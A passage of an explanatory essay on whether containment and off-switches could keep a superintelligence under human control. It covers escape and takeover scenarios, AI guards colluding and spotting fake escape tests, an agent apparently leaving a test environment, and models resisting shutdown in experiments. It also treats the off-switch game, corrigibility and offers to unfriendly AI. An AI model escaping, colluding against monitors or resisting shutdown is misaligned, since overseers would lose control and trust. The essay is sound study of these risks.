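Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together, but the internet has no centre to switch off. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private connections. A government might find it easier to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its main servers. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also leave the AI running wherever it already was, and people would have to remove it without the internet to help them coordinate.

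Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He describes programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI depended on, and others that would hunt it down and delete it. A hunter would have to be able to defeat its target while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to have both, because restrictions strict enough to keep the hunter under control might leave it too weak to win. Its advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from other people.

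These findings are about an AI that has already spread almost everywhere. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which might be enough soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher also describes a short period in which an escaped system still depends on a few computers that people could find. An escape might be reversible during that period, even if the same AI would be unstoppable a month later.

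People can use this period only if they recognise what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country before recommending a response. Real officials would need to know whether they were dealing with an AI or a hostile government, because a response that suited one could be disastrous against the other.

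A superintelligence would presumably also know about this vulnerable period. If it can wait, it has no reason to leave while people could still catch it. The escapes that people undo would therefore mostly involve systems that misjudged their chances or were running out of time, so successful recoveries would be weak evidence about what happens when a more patient system leaves.

Gruetzemacher proposes preparing the rest of the world so that people could recover, though with difficulty, from escapes that would otherwise be permanent. Like Vermeer and Heitzenrater, he would rely on physical and mathematical limits. For example, engineers could give power stations emergency shut-off controls that only people can operate. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because governments are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect their citizens to survive it. Visible preparations might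 even deter an unfriendly system by making its plans less certain to succeed.

If such preparations worked, they would count against the main claim, because they change the world outside the system rather than the goals its builders gave it. But someone would still have to decide to use the shut-off controls.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

Vermeer's hunter is one example of a broader hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent, or a group of them, can keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith finds this hypothesis worryingly plausible.

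The main reason is that a superintelligence might use plans that people could neither foresee nor recognise while it was carrying them out. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in restricting what advanced AIs can do. Foreseeing every plan is harder than recognising one under way. He compares it to asking an expert thief to protect a painting in a museum. The thief might see too many ways to steal it to block them all, while an equally skilled thief would need only one. Guards can partly make up for this by catching a thief in the act, but only if they can tell that a theft is taking place.

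If only a superintelligent agent can tell whether an action is part of an escape, people need superintelligent guards to watch the system. The guards and the system would then have enough power to take over if they cooperated. A guard could knowingly approve an action that was part of an escape, and people would not notice because they can't judge such actions themselves. Adding guards helps only if they would decide differently, and ten copies of one unfriendly system could all make the same choice without communicating.

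People could test AI guards by staging fake escape attempts and checking that the guards raised the alarm. That might work on weaker systems, but a superintelligence may be able to recognize a fake. To prevent superintelligences from colluding, people would again need superhuman help from something they trusted. Carlsmith calls relying on guards that people don't trust "extremely dicey".

Still, he doubts the hypothesis itself for several reasons. Superhuman help need not come from an agent, since a program could be better than any human at finding software flaws without having plans of its own. Other help could come from technology whose properties people can check for themselves. In some contests, the defender's advantage may be large enough for weaker systems to hold off a stronger one, as a one-time pad protects a message from any eavesdropper. And agents that would otherwise collude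 may have no private way to communicate.

Carlsmith's main hope for trustworthy guards is a series of AI systems. People would start with one they had good reason to trust, use it to help them check a slightly more capable one, and continue until they had guards almost as capable as the superintelligence. Using many guards with plenty of computing power might make up for the remaining difference. Suppose the series has five steps and each has a 0.9 chance of producing a trustworthy system if the one before it was trustworthy. The chance that the last guard is trustworthy is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A mistake would also be hard to correct, because an unfriendly guard at the second step could approve an unfriendly successor at the third. Containment that relies on these guards therefore depends on whether people gave good goals to the systems they built before the superintelligence.

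## Whether developers would keep a superintelligence isolated

Containment can fail because a superintelligence gets past the barrier or because its developer never uses one. If a barrier has a 30% chance of holding a superintelligence and the developer has a 10% chance of using it, the chance that containment preserves human control is only 3%. Better engineering might make the barrier more likely to hold, but whether developers use it depends on what they stand to gain and what the law allows.

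Evidence that companies won't isolate a superintelligence doesn't support the main claim, which is about systems that people do isolate. But if nobody would isolate a superintelligence, it would matter little that isolation could have worked.

### Why connecting it pays

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers won't, and that a box would fail anyway. They recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics said nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. Developers have since trained models on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and offered them access to people's email, photos and calendars. An assistant that can read email and search the web makes more money than one that can't, but it also has far more interactions than people can monitor.

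They add that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, control of the future would go to a more reckless company's AI. A simple model shows how this pressure works. Suppose two companies each have a superintelligence and must decide whether to isolate it or connect it. If both isolate, they earn 45 each, because an isolated system can still sell some things, such as proofs and checked programs. If both connect, they earn 50 each. If only one connects, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. But each connected system has a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing. On average, a company then earns:

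| | Rival isolates | Rival connects |
|---|---|---|
| Company isolates | 45 | 9 |
| Company connects | 81 | 40.5 |

The company earns more by connecting its AI than by isolating it, whatever its rival does. But if both companies connect their AIs, they earn less on average than if both had kept them isolated, and everyone else faces a 19 percent chance of catastrophe.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think a connected system is. With these earnings, a company whose rival isolates its system would do the same if it put the chance of catastrophe above 0.5. If the rival connects, the chance has to be above 0.8, because isolating its own system no longer removes the danger. So competition does the most harm among developers who think the risk is moderate, or who expect someone else to take it anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent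 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would go on without him.

A developer with a large lead could isolate its system for a while without being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Suppose leads were similar when the first superintelligence arrived, containment never failed, and researchers had a 25 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to make the system friendly. They would have about a 13 percent chance of succeeding within six months and a 44 percent chance within two years.

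### What developers do now

Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are from about 2024 and 2025, and the industry has kept going in the same direction. The leading models of late 2026 are commercial products that customers use over the internet. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* listed new businesses, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks among the things AI was already helping with. A company could do some of this with an isolated system, but it couldn't use one to serve millions of customers or defend a live network.

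Developers also use their models to build better ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The delay is a precaution, but it still allows the company to use the model in its own research afterward.

There is some evidence that companies will give up money for safety. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents left a test environment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security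 of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But both companies only delayed work on a model, and a delay costs much less than finishing a model and never selling it.

None of these models is a superintelligence, and a company might treat a superintelligence more carefully, just as laboratories handle smallpox more carefully than cold viruses. But the company would have to recognise when a model needed that extra care. If the superintelligence were an improved version of a product that customers already relied on, isolating it would mean withdrawing the product. Customers and shareholders would then be among those pressing the company to release it.

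People inside the industry describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the American government to support international work on ways for everyone to slow down together. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and called for slower improvement so that work on the risks could keep up.

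Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Losing control with the box intact

People could lose control of their future even if a superintelligence remained contained. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a series of small advances in AI could erode human influence over the systems that run society, ending in an existential catastrophe. Their scenario requires only that present trends and incentives continue, without a hostile AI, a sudden takeover or any single major breakthrough.

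Institutions serve people partly because they need their work and obedience. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a general needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. Meanwhile, each ministry or company that hands a decision to an AI may be right that the AI will decide better.

Suppose a government keeps an oracle in a locked building and lets officials consult it about taxes, hospitals and defence. Its advice is good, so they ask for more. If the oracle produces 5,000 recommendations a day, an official who spends ten minutes on each can review 48 in an eight-hour day, or about 1 percent. Departments that wait for a review fall behind those that don't. Ten years later, few officials know how to do the work themselves. The oracle has never left the building and officials could still cut its power,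 but hospitals would stop working if they did. People have lost control because they no longer have a lasting ability to stop or replace the system.

The scenario gives people a reason not to rely on boxes, but it also counts against the main claim. People in it lose control through thousands of decisions they make after building the system, and they could refuse at any point. The system's goals matter less than in the argument about escape, since an oracle with no wish for power could end up running the country. A friendly one might at least warn the officials or insist on teaching them.

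*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash or a public revolt against AI might interrupt that progress and give people a chance to take back decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can prevent the outcome, but expect this to require a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination.

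### Stopping before a superintelligence exists

If developers can't make a superintelligence friendly and wouldn't keep it isolated, governments could forbid them to build one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti, who founded the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti had already argued for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

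The claim about national interests holds only for governments that believe the danger is that great. By September 2026, both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

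A ban also has to define what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the American sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that their bill would prohibit. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the calculations that developers use to train a model. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these main rules:

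- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Anyone who uses between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Countries track existing and new AI chips, and inspectors check what people use them for.
- Governments restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

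The limit on chips makes secret training slow. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. That limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as much. Without the research restrictions, the training limit would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

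Scher and colleagues work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares and accept most of the argument against containment. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence friendly, and that people could not recover from an unfriendly one. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so someone who thought a box had a 90 percent chance of holding could still support their proposed halt. They acknowledge that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

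The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence. Its researchers think people can't prevent it but could postpone it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal fits the main claim well because a delay would give people more time to make the choices that are decisive under that claim.

### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build a superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies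 obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for wanting limits, which is that even "perfectly aligned AI" could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore doesn't accept that a friendly system would make control unnecessary. It also seems to think that an AI's power to escape control depends on how far ahead of people it is. If people can keep control of a system that is only somewhat superhuman, then the claim that containment can't keep a superintelligence under control is true, at most, of systems further ahead.

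The limits need a yardstick, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece of a text before seeing it, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that companies would promise not to go below until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

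Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and argued that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He considers loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss and still make its models more capable at that stage.

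Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at an estimated 52 percent of the speed of the best ones. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a fixed limit would at most halve the rate of progress. A level of capability that was two years away would then be nearly four years away. That delay would be useful, but AI would still reach that level. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

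### Building with limits in place

Someone who thinks a barrier can hold might prefer to build a superintelligence with the barrier in place from the start, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, takes a position close to this. He wants a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, and says Microsoft will develop safety guardrails alongside capabilities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

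Some guardrails, such as training a system to refuse certain requests, are not containment. A plan that put containment first would have to reject the premise that an unfriendly superintelligence can turn any channel into power over people. The company would also have to keep its system isolated while rivals sold connected ones. In the model with two companies, the one that isolates alone earns 9 instead of 40.5. Such a plan therefore probably needs an agreement between competitors almost as much as a ban does, although the agreement would cover how they use a superintelligence, not whether they build one.

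### Whether fatalism serves the industry

Some critics think talk of an unstoppable superintelligence mainly helps the companies trying to build it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, calls its inevitability "manufactured". He argues that executives who warn of the danger present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and few decision-makers. Each company then justifies its haste by pointing to a competitor that might be less careful. He thinks executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. Meanwhile governments neglect people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs.

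The claim that a developer that isolates its AI would lose to a reckless rival is true only while rivals are free to be reckless. Governments have stopped companies from competing in other dangerous ways, so competitive pressure need not be treated as unavoidable. People also have reason to be suspicious when a company uses this claim to explain why it can't slow down.

But O'Sullivan disputes the belief that superintelligence is coming, while the main claim is about what happens if it does. Companies gain much more clearly from the belief that it is coming than from the belief that nobody could control it, which is a good reason to forbid building it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe unfriendly systems would be uncontrollable, are among the industry's strongest opponents. O'Sullivan argues that frightening stories also help companies by justifying enormous valuations. That may be true,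 but it doesn't make the stories false. He also remarks that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, which is less reassuring a year later, now that an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

O'Sullivan's proposals overlap with those of people who fear superintelligence far more than he does. He suggests that governments could require developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Scher and colleagues want such an agreement because they think a superintelligence would probably escape human control, whereas O'Sullivan wants the public to decide what companies build, even if superintelligence never arrives.

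## What people could still change at the last stage

If developers build a superintelligence and it is friendly, then according to the main claim, people have already made every choice that affects their control over it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered leaving people one last choice, after the machine has worked out what it would do but before it acts. If the superintelligence is unfriendly, people may have nothing left to try except offering it something or appealing to it.

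### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly system act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, so that it wouldn't preserve its programmers' moral mistakes. This volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would not just hand him box A. The machine would extend this reasoning much further by predicting what Fred would want after years of learning and argument, doing the same for everyone else, and acting where the predictions agree. A strong wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60 percent. If the predictions were too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut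 down rather than guess.

The programmers would still have to choose how to make the predictions and how to combine them, and a mistake there could be disastrous. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes one such mistake. Bostrom had suggested an imaginary parliament in which delegates for different views bargain with each other, and if they can't agree, chance makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what would happen if 1 percent of delegates wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to the other delegates and the hell is worth −100. The random draw is then worth

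0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to them. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing, so the 1 percent could demand everything in return for not creating the hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note agreeing with Cederborg. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such problems, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out the plan. Arbital also considers the plan far too difficult for a first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine.

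### One person with a veto

Someone who saw the future this parliament had chosen would probably notice that something was wrong. Yudkowsky therefore discussed appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the machine's predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to let the machine proceed or 0 to stop it. He wasn't sure a judge would be necessary, and warned that setting one up safely would be hard.

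The judge gets only a veto because a person who could edit the outcome would be ruling humanity. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge says no, people are no worse off than before they built the machine. But repeated vetoes can become a way of steering. Someone who rejects designs until they find the one they like best out of 16 has used four bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, or 1.6 bits, and thought a team that needed more was incompetent.

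It isn't obvious what the judge should refuse. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge who stopped everything shocking would stop good futures too. In one of his harder cases, the machine predicts that humanity would let infants develop into strange minds of their own instead of growing up as humans. The judge has to decide after seeing the weeping parents and reading the philosophical justification. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get them all right.

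The programmers may also be tempted to interfere once they know the result. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks look at the outcome and are appalled that it has no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, a fault in the machine may turn their world into paperclips. One compromise is to let a single volunteer look, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that answer. Another is to replace the judge with a prediction of what the project's contributors would want, which is used to accept or reject the outcome. If the predicted contributors reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out anyone it predicts would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. If they reject the second outcome as well, the machine shuts down.

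All these arrangements assume that the machine shows its real plan and obeys the judge's decision. An unfriendly superintelligence trying to get past the judge would show whatever plan would win approval. If the machine already has the right aim, the judge can only do harm, by rejecting a good future. So the veto is useful mainly when the machine reports honestly but its designers gave it the wrong aim, as they would have with the flawed parliament.

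In that case, a person could still change the outcome after a superintelligence exists, which counts against the main claim. But the judge would have this power only because the builders had made a machine that tells the truth and waits for an answer. The power also falls short of control, which has to last, because nobody could stop the machine once the judge said yes.

### When the judge shares the designers' mistake

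No ordinary person could understand a whole future, so designers might give the veto to an idealised version of the judge, who knows more and thinks faster. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes how this could go wrong if the designers misunderstand what a human mind is. They try to create an idealised version of a man called Steve, but produce a being that understands everything, including that it doesn't really come from a human. This makes it uncomfortable about overruling anything humans have started, so it approves the launch.

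Nobody else would object either. Steve doesn't understand the mistake, or he would not have joined the project. The machine understands it fully but has no reason to object, because its goal came from the same definitions.

As a precaution, designers might require the idealised judge to approve of the method used to produce that judge, but this could make things worse. If that method shares a flaw with the one that set the machine's aim, a judge who noticed the flaw would reject the method. The rule would then exclude the judges who could have stopped the launch.

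The post also describes simpler failures. The switch might not work, or reckless people who were sure of their aim might remove it. Careful people might disable it after several refusals if they believed it was faulty and a rival was about to launch something worse.

Repeated attempts are a problem even if the switch works. Suppose each design has a 0.2 chance of being good, a 0.6 chance of having a flaw the judge would see, and a 0.2 chance of having only flaws the judge would miss.

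| Procedure | Good launch | Bad launch | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the first design without a judge | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Judge, one try | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Judge, three tries | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Judge, unlimited tries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a team would have launched anyway, having the judge is much better than having none. But each new attempt raises the chance of a bad launch, because the judge will pass any design whose flaws are all hidden. According to Arbital, if a design passed after a dozen attempts, it would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

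If a team would otherwise have kept studying the problem, relying on the judge's veto for three tries raises the chance of a bad launch from zero to 0.39. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares such a team to a driver who would be safer without a seatbelt because he believes it makes every crash harmless. The post accepts that a sane designer might be better off with the veto, as a sane driver is with a seatbelt.

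### Why a machine might let people stop it

A machine might have its own reasons to wait for the judge's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

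Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average, and stopping is worth 0. If a perfect judge would allow the act only when it was good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by its own standards if it leaves the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

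Real judges make mistakes. If the judge gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than stopping only while *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If the judge is worse than that, the robot should switch itself off, which is harmless. The danger comes from a robot that expects its act to be good, because it would respond to a poor judge by acting without permission.

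*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. In a second version, Rob is more confident that the booking is good for her, and the range is −10 to 90. The same kind of calculation shows how often Alice could be wrong before Rob would do better by not asking her.

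| What the robot believes about the act | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is best while the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (probability 0.4) | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.012 |

In the last row, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel, and Rob should stop asking her if she makes more than about one mistake in 80. A completely certain robot would wait only for a human who never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. A superintelligence might view every adult the same way, since people would find its plans so hard to judge.

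People may do better than a fixed error rate suggests, because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula with this property. In one version, a person allows the act worth +10 about 73 percent of the time and the act worth −20 only 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.4 in the first example.

Designers could also make the machine less sure of itself. But a machine that is unsure of everything is too ineffective to be useful, and uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the machine should be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, but no more.

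Even a well-meaning machine with the right amount of doubt might not wait for people's approval. Neth points out that a machine built to pay special attention to the worst case may prefer not to learn what people want, because the evidence could mislead it. It might also mistake a yes for a no. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that information only the machine has can lead it to resist shutdown even if its goals match people's. For example, a machine that knew a dam was about to burst might not have time to convince an engineer who wanted to switch the machine off.

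### A machine with nothing left to ask

In the game, the robot can learn what people want only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky's main objection to this approach develops that possibility. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection using a machine that is unsure which of several goals is right.

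Suppose a machine is unsure which of two equally likely goals is right, and a future that fulfils one is worthless according to the other. If it guesses, it can expect to achieve 50% of the best possible result. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right goal with less skill and achieve 70%, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the machine would do better still to avoid shutdown and study people until it knows which goal is right, because it could then achieve nearly 100%. Deferring to people helps only because they know something the machine doesn't, so it gains nothing by deferring once it has learned everything it can from them.

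If the machine can foresee that it will one day do better without people, it has a reason to protect itself now, even before it has finished learning.

If the AI learns the right goal, people lose their control but may be quite content. Losing control becomes a problem if the AI learns a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so people hope it will let them switch it off and get the colour right themselves. Instead, it asks them for the colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain only about the colour, not about whether to make paperclips.

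Russell replied in the same article that this AI starts out giving no probability to anything except paperclips. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, but evidence can quickly raise a small one. Suppose the AI starts with a one-in-a-million chance that what people say is true, and each human protest is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. After six independent protests, the odds are about even. Russell argued that the AI will act cautiously and ask permission until it is sure. He added that if a machine's goal was very slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, it would probably still do far better for them than they could do alone.

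Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop asking when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He also thinks that any rule people can now state for learning human values would lead the machine to values far from the real ones. People contradict themselves and do things they regret, so the rule has to specify which behaviour reveals what they want. If the rule is wrong about this, more observation may not help, because the machine will interpret new behaviour by the same rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that supports Yudkowsky. Carey found that a machine with wrong starting assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework designed to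 prevent this.

Russell is right that a machine with good starting assumptions could defer to people for a long time, giving them time to find mistakes. But the machine would stop deferring once it had learned enough, and whether that turned out well would depend on a rule its builders had chosen. The machine's uncertainty therefore seems better suited to providing a temporary off switch than lasting control.

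### Building a machine that accepts correction

For people to keep a working switch permanently, the machine would have to accept correction even when it had nothing to learn from it. This is the aim of research on corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

- The machine tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
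- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct or stop it as it changes.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down isn't enough. If the reward is smaller than what it expects from carrying on, it will protect itself from shutdown, and if the reward is larger, it will try to get people to press the shutdown button. Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this. He made six assumptions about how the machine chooses, including that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Under those assumptions, the machine will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when it isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens afterward. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues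 could achieve was a machine that was indifferent to whether the button was pressed. Such a machine would have no reason to repair a broken button.

Thorstad thinks it is easy to exaggerate how hard it would be to get a machine to stop when asked. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it prefers to drop them when he asks. A machine might likewise prefer to carry on unless someone asked it to stop. But even a dog that obeys every call may learn to stay out of earshot, so the machine would also have to be willing to hear the request.

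Another approach is to rank the machine's aims. A machine that adds up its points will disable the switch if doing so loses 1,000 points but saves a plan worth 5,000. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts obeying people, keeping the switch available and telling the truth ahead of the task, so that no plan is valuable enough to justify violating them. The paper also shows that a corrigible machine need not be beneficial. It will stop when told to, but people may not tell it in time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch game assumes an AI already trying to serve people, and proposes a method for making an AI corrigible whatever its goal. If such a method worked on a superintelligence, people could survive a mistake about its goals.

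These designs assume that developers can give a machine the preferences they intend. Training might do this directly, by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Existing systems give some evidence of how well this has worked. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to carry on in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them more clearly how to comply.

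Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear requests, and notes that none of these models was about to do serious harm. This reading of the experiment is fair, but it is only mildly reassuring about superintelligence, because a system planning a treacherous turn would also comply while it was weak.

A corrigible superintelligence would fit the main claim, because its builders would have decided in advance that people would keep control. People would still have to decide how to use that control, and they could go on deciding for as long as the machine ran.

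### Offers to an unfriendly system

If a system is neither friendly nor corrigible, people can still try to make cooperation worth more to it than taking over. Carlsmith calls this rewarding cooperation. The system in the earlier example rated its present situation at 80 and an escape attempt with a 0.95 chance of success at 95. If people offer it something that would raise its situation to 99, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability *c*, then cooperating is worth 80 + 19*c* to it. This is more than 95 if *c* is above about 0.79.

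If the system's chance of success is 0.999, the same offer fails even if the system is certain people will pay. Carlsmith calls this the problem of dominance. A system that can take whatever it wants has little reason to accept only part of it. He is therefore most hopeful about offers to weaker, earlier AIs, but he thinks offers might also help with a superintelligence whose goals are only partly wrong or whose opportunities are limited.

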